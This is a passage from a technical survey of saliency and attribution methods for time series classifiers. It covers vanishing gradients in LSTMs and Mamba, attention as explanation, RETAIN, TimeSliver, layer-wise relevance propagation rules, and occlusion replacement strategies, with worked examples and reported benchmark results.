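∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_(T−1)) · … · (∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t) · ∂h_t/∂x_t.

The factors in brackets number T − t, one for each later step. For an LSTM, Ismail and colleagues expand each factor and drop the terms that contain recurrent weights, arguing that these vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. That leaves

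∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) ≈ o_t · (1 − tanh²(c_t)) · f_t.

All three parts lie between 0 and 1, so the product shrinks as the number of steps grows.

This approximation exaggerates the fading. An LSTM also hands its cell state from step to step, and that route bypasses the output gate and the tanh function. If we hold the gates fixed, the gradient along the cell state is a product of forget gates alone:

∂c_T/∂c_t = f_(t+1) · f_(t+2) · … · f_T.

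The factor o_T · (1 − tanh²(c_T)) appears only once, at the final step. Suppose that at every step the forget gate is 0.99, the output gate is 0.8 and tanh²(c) is 0.25. The approximation multiplies the gradient by 0.594 per step, which leaves about 10⁻²³ of it after 100 steps. Along the cell state, the forget gates keep 37 percent of the gradient over the same 100 steps, and the final factor of 0.6 reduces this to 22 percent. With forget gates of 0.9, they would keep only about 0.003 percent. How much the gradient fades therefore depends on the gate values the network learned, and two LSTMs of the same design can differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

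A tiny gradient can be correct, as in the earlier intensive-care example, because the same product determines how much of an early reading remains in the cell state. The map is wrong when the state still depends on an early input but the gradient has almost vanished. A single recurrent unit with the update h_t = tanh(3h_(t−1) + x_t) shows how this can happen. If h_0 = 0, x_1 = 1 and every later input is zero, the unit climbs to about 0.995 within a few steps and stays there. If x_1 = −1, it settles at about −0.995. After 100 steps the output depends entirely on step 1, but the unit is saturated, so each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03 and step 1 gets a saliency score of practically zero.

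Integrated gradients should recover the missing score, since its scores must add up to the change in output. But with an all-zero baseline, almost all of that change happens just after the path leaves the baseline, and evenly spaced sample points along the path miss it. Checking this sum (the completeness check) would expose the error. Integrated gradients skews towards late steps on hospital data, as a later section describes.

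### Tests with boxes and brain scans

Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 time steps and 100 channels. They added 1 to every value inside a fixed box of observations for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by the quality of its gradient map.

| Model | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
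|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The plain LSTM's accuracy on the early box is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It had not learned the signal, so its map could not show reliance on the box. The middle box is better evidence of vanishing saliency. The LSTM classified 98.6 percent of those series correctly, so it must have used the box, yet its map scored 0.000. In the example the paper plots, the high scores fall in the last few steps, after the box has ended.

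Weighted Jaccard similarity, the measure of map quality, compares the map with the size of the input, including the noise, instead of with the true location of the box. For each observation, it takes the smaller and the larger of the input's absolute value |x| and the saliency score R, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a box filled all 100 channels for 30 steps, a perfect map with ones inside and zeros outside would score only about 0.23. The measure also depends on scale, so a map that ranked every observation correctly but used saliency scores of 0.001 would get a similarity of 0.000 after rounding. Max pooling, which keeps each hidden unit's largest value over time, scores close to zero wherever the box is, so recency doesn't explain its poor result.

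The brain-scan test does not use this measure. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to distinguish people who were gambling from people doing a working-memory task, using functional MRI recordings of 360 brain regions. Each series had 38 time steps from the task followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so a saliency map should give those steps mostly low scores. Rest made up 21 percent of the steps but more than 70 percent of the observations with saliency scores in the top tenth for the LSTM.

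Deleting that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 points. Ismail and colleagues then deleted the observations that a second model, with input-cell attention, ranked highest, and the original LSTM's accuracy fell by 6 points. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence, because it shows that the LSTM relied on observations its own map had missed. The gradients may still have measured sensitivity correctly. A small change to the input during the rest period passes through few forget gates and can easily shift the output, even though the period contains no evidence about the task.

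### The same bias in state-space models

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks whose memory update is linear, h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) plus a term for the new input. In Mamba, the best-known recent example, A_t depends on the current input, much like a forget gate. These models are now used for time series classification, and *MambaSL* (2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy with a single Mamba layer.

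Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that an input's influence on a later output of such a layer decays exponentially with the distance between them. They define influence as the size of the gradient, so the theorem applies directly to plain gradient maps. The proof requires the entries of A_t to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the largest entry sets the rate of decay. They found the predicted decay in Mamba language models of several sizes, both before and during training.

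They also trained classifiers to recognise small photographs, each read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, then replaced some pixels with noise. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 percent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66 percent. A transformer, which connects all positions directly through attention, fell from 58 to 54 percent with noise at the end and to 45 percent with noise at the start. A map that highlighted Mamba's last steps would correctly show where it is vulnerable, but would be a poor guide to the evidence it uses. The last 32 pixels are just the bottom row of the photograph, which could hardly identify the object on its own, so Mamba must also be using earlier pixels to reach 67 percent.

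How far this applies to time series classifiers depends on their last layers. A classifier that pools the outputs of all time steps gives early inputs a shorter route to the prediction. Wang and colleagues instead propose fixing one entry of A_t at 1, so that part of the memory never decays, and another at 0. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) points out that earlier studies established when Mamba forgets but not what it forgets. A user would need to know both to tell a correct low score from a misleading one.

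### Input-cell attention

Input-cell attention gives every time step a short route to the output. At step t, an ordinary LSTM receives only x_t. The modified network works as follows:

1. It collects all the inputs so far, x_1 to x_t, as the rows of a table X_t.
2. A small network computes r sets of weights, A_t = softmax(W_2 · tanh(W_1 · X_tᵀ)). The softmax function makes the weights in each set positive and gives them a sum of 1.
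3. The product M_t = A_t · X_t contains r weighted averages of the inputs.
4. The LSTM's gates and candidate content use M_t in place of x_t. In the experiments, the r averages were themselves averaged into a single vector.

An observation from step 1 is now part of the input at step 100, and its gradient passes through only one attention weight and one cell update. If all 100 weights were equal, the attention weight would multiply the gradient by 0.01, a factor hundreds of times larger than the product of 100 forget gates at 0.9. The short route has to be available throughout the series. When Ismail and colleagues applied attention only at the last 10 steps, saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still eventually vanished.

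The box results support the method, with some exceptions. When the box moved from one series to the next, the modified LSTM reached only 77.6 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for an LSTM with self-attention, which averages the hidden states instead of the inputs. Combining the two kinds of attention raised the early-box map score to 0.124 but lowered the middle and late scores to 0.014, well below the scores either kind achieved alone.

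A more basic objection is that input-cell attention changes the model. A hospital that already uses an LSTM cannot use the method to explain an alarm the LSTM has raised. It would have to train a new network, and the map would explain that network's predictions, not the LSTM's. The brain-scan test suggests that the two models can rely on much of the same evidence, but a user would have to check this for each pair of models. The objection no longer applies if the hospital replaces the LSTM with the new network.

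### Attention weights as explanations

In the standard design of a recurrent network with attention, the network computes a hidden state h_t for each time step, and the attention layer combines these states into Σ α_t · h_t, with positive weights α_t that sum to 1. Each α_t weights a hidden state that already mixes information from many steps, so although the weights look like a saliency map, α_t does not directly measure the importance of time step t.

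Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading of attention on text. In a bidirectional LSTM that identified diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, they compared how attention and gradients ranked the words. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was 0.38 for patients predicted to have diabetes. In a network without recurrent layers it was 0.68, which fits the idea that mixing steps weakens the agreement. Fading gradients probably don't explain the weak agreement, because attention agreed just as poorly with the effect of removing each word. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that led to almost the same prediction. For one film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

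Replying in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layers that compute them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, which leaves a great deal of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter also forced all the weights to be equal. On a news task, this hardly changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy (0.964 to 0.960), so shuffling the weights there proves little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

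They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, and succeeded, although the weights differed less than those in the earlier search. For diabetes, one model matched the original F1 score of 0.775 with weights that differed from the original ones by 0.41 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. They also gave the original LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that reads each word in isolation. It scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's attention had clearly found words that are informative about diabetes, but a weight can mark an informative word without measuring how much the LSTM's own prediction depends on it.

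Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by setting weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the predicted class. They also removed items in ranked order until the class changed. In 10 of 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later study in which attention was faithful for tasks that compare two texts but not for tasks with a single sequence, which are closer to time series classification.

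A direct test on time series gave a worse result, with attention maps scoring almost the same as random ones. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on four artificial datasets with planted signals, and the models reached 95 to 100 percent accuracy. Maps made from the attention weights had AUPRC values of 0.35, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.08, compared with 0.35, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.08 for random scores. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients raised the values to between 0.54 and 0.67, so the signal's location could be recovered from the model, but not from attention alone.

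### RETAIN: attention with a readable sum

One response is to keep the recurrent mixing out of the quantities that attention combines. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed such a model for medical records, in which each time step is a visit and each channel is a diagnosis, drug or procedure code. The model turns every visit into a vector v_j by a purely linear step. Two recurrent networks read the visits from last to first and produce a weight α_j for each visit and a vector of weights β_j for the entries of v_j. The prediction depends on the sum Σ α_j · β_j ⊙ v_j. Because v_j is linear in the codes, the contribution of code k at visit j is

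α_j · w · (β_j ⊙ e_k) · x_(j,k),

where w contains the output weights and e_k is the vector for code k. These contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant.

On a task of predicting heart failure from 18 months of records, RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.79 for logistic regression. Making the model readable therefore reduced its performance on this task by almost nothing. Choi and colleagues had RETAIN read visits in reverse order partly so that recent visits would tend to receive more attention. A RETAIN map that favours the last time steps can thus be faithful, because the model uses the same weights to make its prediction.

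The formula treats α and β as fixed, although both depend on the whole record. Suppose two visits each have an attention weight of 0.5 and would add 2 to the class score at full weight. Each contributes 1, but if we remove one, the other's weight rises to 1 and the total is still 2. Choi and colleagues show a similar interaction in one patient's record. Adding two drugs for an irregular heartbeat lowered the predicted risk from 0.247 to 0.217 and also reduced the contributions of two heart conditions, an indirect effect that the drugs' own scores don't include.

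### TimeSliver: adding up the segments

TimeSliver removes this dependence on other time steps. It has no recurrent layer and describes each short segment of the series, usually 4 to 10 steps long, in two ways. A convolutional filter bank produces a vector of learned features, Q_k for segment k. Separately, the model sorts each channel's values into bins, such as low, medium and high, and records in Z_k what fraction of the segment falls in each bin. It multiplies every entry of Z_k by every entry of Q_k and adds the products over all segments:

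P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki · Q_kj.

A linear layer with weights w_ij then computes the class score. As with a class activation map, we can swap the order of the sums to get segment k's contribution, Σ_ij w_ij · Z_ki · Q_kj. No segment's term depends on the contents of a distant segment, and no gradient has to be backpropagated through time. The sum discards the order of the segments, so Pandey and colleagues add positional information to the learned features on datasets where this improves accuracy.

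TimeSliver's published scores differ slightly from these contributions because it reports positive and negative evidence separately and divides each term by its largest value in any segment. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the class score. Without the division they would, and the average AUPRC on the planted signals would fall by only about 1.5 percent. Like most class activation maps, a TimeSliver map has no channel axis.

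On the four planted-signal datasets, TimeSliver's AUPRC was between 0.94 and 0.99. The best competing method varied by dataset and scored between 0.67 and 0.96. The gains were much smaller on real data. For those tests, Pandey and colleagues retrained several networks on only the highest-ranked time steps and measured the area under the accuracy curve for up to 20 percent of the steps. For classifying sleep stages from brain activity (EEG), TimeSliver scored 14.5 out of a possible 20, compared with 14.2 for integrated gradients on a convolutional network and 9.3 for random scores.

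TimeSliver's accuracy relative to other models also varies. Across 26 standard datasets, it averaged 75.6 percent, slightly above the best model Pandey and colleagues compared it with. In the map experiments, however, it was less accurate than the convolutional network, reaching 72 percent against 78 on classifying sleep stages and 88 against 92 on detecting engine faults. Someone who needs the most accurate sleep classifier would do better to keep the convolutional network and explain it with integrated gradients, since the resulting map scores almost as well as TimeSliver's in the retraining test.

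## Relevance propagation: passing the output back layer by layer

RETAIN and TimeSliver can split a class score into contributions because they compute the score as a sum. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) attempts the same split for an already trained network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts with the class score and works backwards. Each unit receives a quantity called relevance and divides it among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the relevance scores of the observations should add up to the class score. Computing these scores takes one forward and one backward pass.

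### Dividing a sum

Most layers compute weighted sums, z_j = Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j, where a_i is the value of unit i in the layer below, w_ij a weight and b_j a constant. The epsilon rule gives unit i

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i · w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j.

The fraction is unit i's share of the sum, and the small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Activation functions such as ReLU and tanh pass their relevance on unchanged.

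Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, giving it a value of 2, and the unit receives a relevance of 2. With ε = 0, the inputs get 3 and −1, so the second counts as evidence against the class. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, the unit's value is only 0.1, but it can still receive a relevance of 2 if the next layer multiplies its value by 20. The inputs then get 60 and −58. Setting ε to 0.1 halves these scores to 30 and −29, but the stabiliser also absorbs half of the relevance, reducing their total from 2 to 1.

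The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by distributing relevance over positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the rule as giving the positive contributions α times the relevance and the negative ones −β times, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. For a relevance of 2 and contributions of 3 and −2.9, α = 2 and β = 1 give scores of 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores are 2 and 0, and evidence against the class disappears from the map. The scores stay moderate in both cases, but they would be the same for contributions of 3 and −1, so they no longer show how strongly the second input opposed the first.

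The constant b_j also receives a share of the relevance, which is not passed back any further. In the largest-value detector, the quantity inside the sigmoid is 4 · 5 − 8 = 12. Step 2 gets a relevance of 20 and the constant gets −8, so the map's total differs from the class score. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, tried spreading the constants' shares evenly over the inputs. This restored exact conservation, but the resulting maps did slightly worse than the ordinary ones in a word-deletion test.

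### From a convolution to time steps

In a convolutional layer, LRP applies its rule at each position of the filter, and an observation's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the windows that cover it. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) responds to peaks. On the series (0, 1, 4, 2, 0), it fits in three positions, where its sums are −2, 5 and 0, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. If the network averages the three outputs and multiplies the average by 3, the class score is 5, all of it from the middle window. The epsilon rule with ε = 0 assigns scores of −1, 8 and −2 to the values 1, 4 and 2 in that window. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns all 5 to the middle value and 0 to its neighbours, although the filter used all three values to detect the peak.

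If a network ends in global average pooling, the relevance of position t in the last convolutional layer is Σ_k w_k · A_k(t) / L, which is the class activation map divided by the number of positions. LRP then propagates this relevance back to the observations, so it can provide the channel scores that class activation maps usually lack. Max pooling needs a separate rule. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) assigns all the relevance to the largest value in each pool, so under this rule LRP, like integrated gradients, assigns zero to step 5 of the detector.

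### When LRP equals gradient times input

Ancona and colleagues prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as an older method, gradient times input, if ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, as in many convolutional networks. The proof works backwards through the layers, with ε = 0. Suppose every unit j in one layer has a relevance equal to its value times its gradient, R_j = z_j · g_j. The z_j cancels in the epsilon rule, which leaves R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · g_j, and that sum is the gradient at unit i. The match also holds across a ReLU, because its gradient is 1 when it is active and both methods give zero when it is inactive. In the peak example, multiplying the gradients −1, 2 and −1 by the values 1, 4 and 2 gives −1, 8 and −2, the same scores as the epsilon rule.

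*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had derived the same result for piecewise-linear networks, including those with max pooling. A benchmark that lists epsilon-LRP and gradient times input as separate methods for such a network therefore tests the same method twice.

LRP and gradient times input no longer give equal scores when the activation function is curved. The output of tanh at 3 is 0.995, but its gradient there is only 0.0099, so gradient times input gives a score of 0.03 while LRP passes back the full 0.995. LRP in effect uses the average slope between 0 and 3 instead of the slope at 3. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does the same when its baseline is zero, and Ancona and colleagues prove that it gives the same scores as LRP in networks without additive constants if every activation function is zero at zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so LRP in effect divides a value near 0.5 by the sigmoid's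 input. When that input is close to zero, the resulting multiplier is very large, and the scores concentrate on a few of the network's inputs.

### Dividing a product

An LSTM applies nonlinear functions and also multiplies gates by signals. A product is not a sum of separate contributions, so its relevance can't be divided in proportion to them. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.4, the product is 0.2, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. Gradient times input assigns the full 0.2 to each factor, which doubles the total and violates conservation.

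In 2017, Arras and colleagues proposed assigning all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argued that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, because shrinking the product limits how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. Other researchers assign some of the relevance to the gate. The table shows the percentage each rule assigns to the gate and the signal when the gate is 0.5.

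| Rule | Signal 0.4: gate, signal | Signal −0.4: gate, signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Proportional to the values | 56, 44 | 500, −400 |
| Proportional to the absolute values | 56, 44 | 56, 44 |
| Half each | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The proportional rule treats the product as if it were a sum, so it has the same cancellation problem as the epsilon rule. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give a mathematical reason for assigning the relevance to the signal instead. They measure relevance from the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate keeps its actual value. Because only the signal differs, it receives all the relevance. The result is exact if the signal passes through ReLU or no activation function, and approximate for the tanh of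 a standard LSTM.

The same rule also fills the gap in DeepLIFT's treatment of products. When Poerner and colleagues applied it to LSTMs in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), DeepLIFT performed about as well as LRP.

### One step of an LSTM cell

Suppose the forget gate is 0.9, the old memory 2, the input gate 0.5 and the new signal 0.4. The new memory is

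0.9 · 2 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.

The epsilon rule gives 90 percent of the relevance to the past and 10 percent to the present. All of the 90 percent then goes to the old memory and all of the 10 percent to the new signal, and neither gate receives any. The new signal is computed from the current observations and the previous hidden state, so part of the 10 percent also passes to earlier time steps.

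If earlier steps had the same values, the memory was 2 throughout and each step back keeps 90 percent of what remains. After ten steps, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35 percent is left, and the last ten signals have taken the other 65 percent. In general, the share that reaches the memory k steps back is

f_t · f_(t−1) · … · f_(t−k+1) · c_(t−k) / c_t.

Arras and colleagues conclude from the product of forget gates that only the most recent steps will receive relevance unless the gates equal 1. The same product causes vanishing saliency, but relevance propagation also divides by c_t, so a step's relevance depends on its share of the memory. Suppose a spike puts 2 into the memory and the next 100 steps add nothing, with the forget gate still at 0.9. The gradient along the cell state has almost vanished by then, but the spike still gets all of the memory's relevance because nothing else contributed to what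 is left. An early observation loses its share only when later steps contribute, although a memory that has shrunk this far will usually have little relevance to redistribute.

### Tests against gradients and occlusion

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared the rules on two arithmetic tasks where the relevant time steps are known. Each time step holds one random number, which appears in one channel at two steps, a and b, and in a second channel at all the others. The network has to output the sum n_a + n_b in one task and the difference n_a − n_b in the other, so a good map should put all its relevance on steps a and b. They trained 50 LSTMs per task, each with a single hidden unit, and computed maps for 2,500 test series of 13 or 14 steps.

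They also ran a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes. They removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the most relevant word, and measured the loss of accuracy.

The first two columns below give the percentage of relevance on the two correct steps, ignoring signs. The last column is scaled so that random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion of the class probability scores 100. Occlusion replaces one step at a time with zeros and records the change in the output. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, separates a chosen word's contribution from the rest during the forward pass.

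| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| LRP, proportional | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| LRP, absolute values | 18 | 15 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | 54 | 42 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 98 | 66 |
| Occlusion of the class score or output | 100 | 25 | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100 | 49 | 92 |

Spreading relevance evenly over all time steps would put about 15 percent on the correct two, so the two proportional rules almost entirely failed to find them. Occlusion failed on subtraction, probably because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training, and a series with one missing was unlike that data. The word deletion test favours occlusion, which chooses words in almost the same way as the test removes them, yet LRP came close to occlusion with only one backward pass. LRP's lead over gradient times input,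 97 against 66, shows that the two methods give different results in a gated network.

Ancona and colleagues also reported results for LRP on recurrent networks, but Arras and colleagues consider those results inconclusive. The maps used ordinary gradients at the products, which breaks conservation of relevance.

The arithmetic task is a regression problem for the smallest possible LSTM. Arras and colleagues treat success on it as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a method works on complex models. They also describe a test by Yang and colleagues (2018) that is closer to time series classification. An LSTM read sequences of handwritten digits and predicted whether each contained a zero, and LRP gave high relevance to the positions of the zeros.

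### When a gate decides the outcome

The signal-takes-all rule assumes that gates control information without carrying any, but this isn't always true of trained networks. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that the rule worked less well on arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that the larger networks stored the numbers in their gates.

A game in the same paper shows the problem more clearly. A player moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only if the player has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM reads the whole sequence of moves and predicts the final reward. The trained network stored whether the moneybag had been picked up and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. The rule that gives all relevance to the signal assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, although the reward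 would have been zero without it. The proportional and half-each rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag and the moves leading up to it.

A hospital model could work the same way if, for example, an early laboratory result determined whether later fevers affected its prediction. The map would highlight the fevers but omit the laboratory result. Switching to another rule is not a reliable fix, because the two rules that identified the moneybag did badly on standard LSTMs. The LSTM in the game had no forget or output gates, and its input gate depended only on the network's earlier outputs, so there were fewer paths along which relevance could be misassigned.

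### State-space models

Mamba multiplies the old memory by A_t and the new input by B_t, then uses a third factor, C_t, to turn the memory into an output. All three factors depend on the input, but *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) points out that the recurrence is linear when they are held fixed, so LRP can then treat it as an ordinary sum.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as constants, so they receive no relevance. Mamba also multiplies the result by a separate gate, and MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between these two factors. The paper measures faithfulness on images as the gap between two deletion curves, one removing the least relevant parts first and the other the most relevant. MambaLRP scored 4.7, integrated gradients 1.2 and gradient times input about zero. When the factors in the memory update were not treated as constants,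 MambaLRP's score dropped to 0.14.

Giving the separate gate no relevance lowered the score to 3.6, and a test on film reviews showed a similar drop from 1.98 to 1.58. This reverses the finding for LSTMs, where an equal split did no better than chance at choosing words. A likely reason is that Mamba's gate uses x · sigmoid(x), which has no upper limit and can carry content of its own, while an LSTM's gate stays between 0 and 1. The best rule for a product therefore depends on what the network uses it for.

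Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, let a baseline settle the question. Like DeepLIFT, their method measures changes from that baseline. If a gate changes from g₀ by Δg and a signal from s₀ by Δs, they receive

R_gate = s₀ · Δg + ½ · Δg · Δs  and  R_signal = g₀ · Δs + ½ · Δg · Δs.

In the earlier example, the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 0.4. If the baseline has the same gate value but a signal of zero, the signal receives all the relevance. If the baseline has the same signal but a closed gate, the gate receives all of it. If both are zero in the baseline, each receives half. A moneybag that opens a gate would therefore receive credit, provided the gate is closed in the baseline. However, the map now depends on the choice of baseline.

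On images, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP when the deletion test replaced pixels with an average colour, but no longer did when the test blurred them. MambaLIFT's scores add up almost exactly to the change in output in both cases, but Kakati and Puhan themselves warn that this does not establish faithfulness.

*READ*, by Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), needs no backward pass. For video classifiers based on Mamba, it writes the final memory as a sum with one term per position, each equal to the content added there times all the later decay factors. This sum is exact, but converting it into contributions to the class score requires an approximation, because later layers transform the result. To score whole frames, the method divides each contribution by the square root of a measure of how much any content at that position could have reached the output. This offsets the advantage of positions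 the model processes last, but it may also hide a real effect, since a model whose memory decays does depend more on those positions.

Software can now apply LRP to almost any architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic tensor operations instead of whole layers, and these rules cover all 3,421 operations in a small Mamba language model. This coverage lets the software produce a relevance map, but the map's quality still depends on the rule chosen for each multiplication.

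### Recordings from the brain and from machines

Researchers have applied LRP to brain recordings more than once, but the results are only partly about time steps. In *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (2018), Thomas and colleagues applied it to a network with an LSTM that identifies a person's mental state from functional MRI. The LSTM reads the slices of a single brain scan in order, so its steps are positions in the brain. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), Thomas and colleagues plotted relevance over time by combining maps from successive scans, used only correct predictions, and checked the maps against a database of brain regions associated with each state. That comparison measures how plausible the maps are more than how faithful they are to the model.

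*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) directly tests how well LRP ranks time windows, using three-second recordings from electrodes inside the brain. It divides the recordings into 100-millisecond windows, ranks the windows by relevance, and replaces the top one, two, three or five with each channel's average. For both classes, this lowered the predicted probability of the correct class more than replacing random windows did. The ranking came from relevance maps averaged over each class, so the test supports using LRP to find when a class is usually recognisable, and less directly supports using it to explain a single recording.

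For transformers that read EEG, *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) reports that deletion guided by each recording's own LRP map had 15.5 times the effect of random deletion. When one averaged map was used for all recordings, LRP-guided deletion had 7.6 times the effect of random deletion, while deletion guided by averaged gradient-times-input maps was barely more effective than random. The standard deviation of the effect across recordings was larger than the mean. The test ranked channels by their relevance summed over time, so it provides little evidence about individual time steps.

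Anyone comparing such results has to check which rules produced the maps. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long a machine will keep working, also labels its maps LRP. But at the LSTM, it distributes relevance using only the absolute values of the input weights. Those weights are the same for every series and time step, so this part of the calculation does not depend on the measurements or the gates.

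## Removing time steps: occlusion, Shapley values and segments

Removal methods only require running the model, so they work on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests, and on models available only through an API. Gradient methods and relevance propagation also require access to a network's internals. The simplest removal method is occlusion, which replaces part of the series, runs the model again and records how much the output changes.

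### Occlusion

To score a part S of the series, which may be one observation, all channels at one time step or a window of consecutive steps, occlusion works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original series to get F(x), the output for the class in question.
2. Replace the values in S according to the replacement rule and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new output from F(x). A positive score means that S supported the class.
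4. Restore S and move on to the next part.

A map for the intensive-care model's last prediction takes 1,344 extra runs if observations are replaced one at a time, but only 48 if whole time steps are. Ismail and colleagues distinguish feature occlusion, which replaces contiguous regions, from feature ablation, which can replace any group of observations together. Feature permutation shuffles values among the series in a batch, so each replacement comes from another series. For models that predict at every step, the software library *Time Interpret* (2023) includes a version of occlusion that replaces only the latest time step.

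### What to put in the gap

The replacement rule can change the size of a score and even its sign. The peak detector from the previous section, whose filter has weights (−1, 2, −1), gives the series (0, 1, 4, 2, 0) a class score of 5. The table shows the effect of replacing the 4 under different rules.

| Replacement | New value | Class score | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | −1 |
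| Average of the series | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Uniform noise between 0 and 4 | varies | 4.1 on average | 0.9 on average |
| Value from another series | 6 | 9 | −4 |
| Previous value | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Line between the neighbours | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Replacing with zero assumes that zero means "no information". Here the zero turns the neighbouring values, 1 and 2, into two new peaks, so removing the real peak raises the class score. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, tested the assumption on 49 two-class datasets. They trained ROCKET, a classifier based on random convolutional filters, on each dataset and then gave it an all-zero series. In 42 cases the model gave one class a probability above 95 percent. Replacing with zero also makes any observation that is already zero appear irrelevant, as *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) points out.

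Replacing a time step with an average value assumes that typical values carry no evidence. The average can be local, taken over the series itself, or global, taken over the whole dataset. If a patient has had a fever for all 48 hours, the local average is also a feverish temperature, so the replacement hides the model's reliance on the fever. The global average avoids this problem. Some methods instead average all training series at each time step, but if the series contain rhythms with different timing, the result can be almost flat and resemble none of them.

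Tonekaboni and colleagues use uniform noise in their version of feature occlusion. This treats every value in a range as equally plausible and can add peaks and slopes that affect the model's output. The score also varies with the random draw, anywhere from −1 to 2 in the example, so a stable score requires many draws. Their augmented feature occlusion (AFO) instead draws from the values that the channel takes in the data, to avoid off-distribution inputs. Each value is realistic by itself but may not fit its surroundings. For example, a heart rate of 140 is plausible, but not as a single reading between two readings of 70.

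Carrying the previous value forward assumes that nothing new happened, so it measures only what the step added. Interpolation draws a straight line across the gap, which avoids sudden jumps but preserves any steady trend, so it cannot reveal that a model relies on the trend. *Implet* (Meng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a random smooth curve. The curve passes through randomly chosen values with the same mean and spread as the series, and matches the series' level and slope at both ends of the gap. This removes slow movements that an average or a line would leave in place, but it can introduce new bumps.

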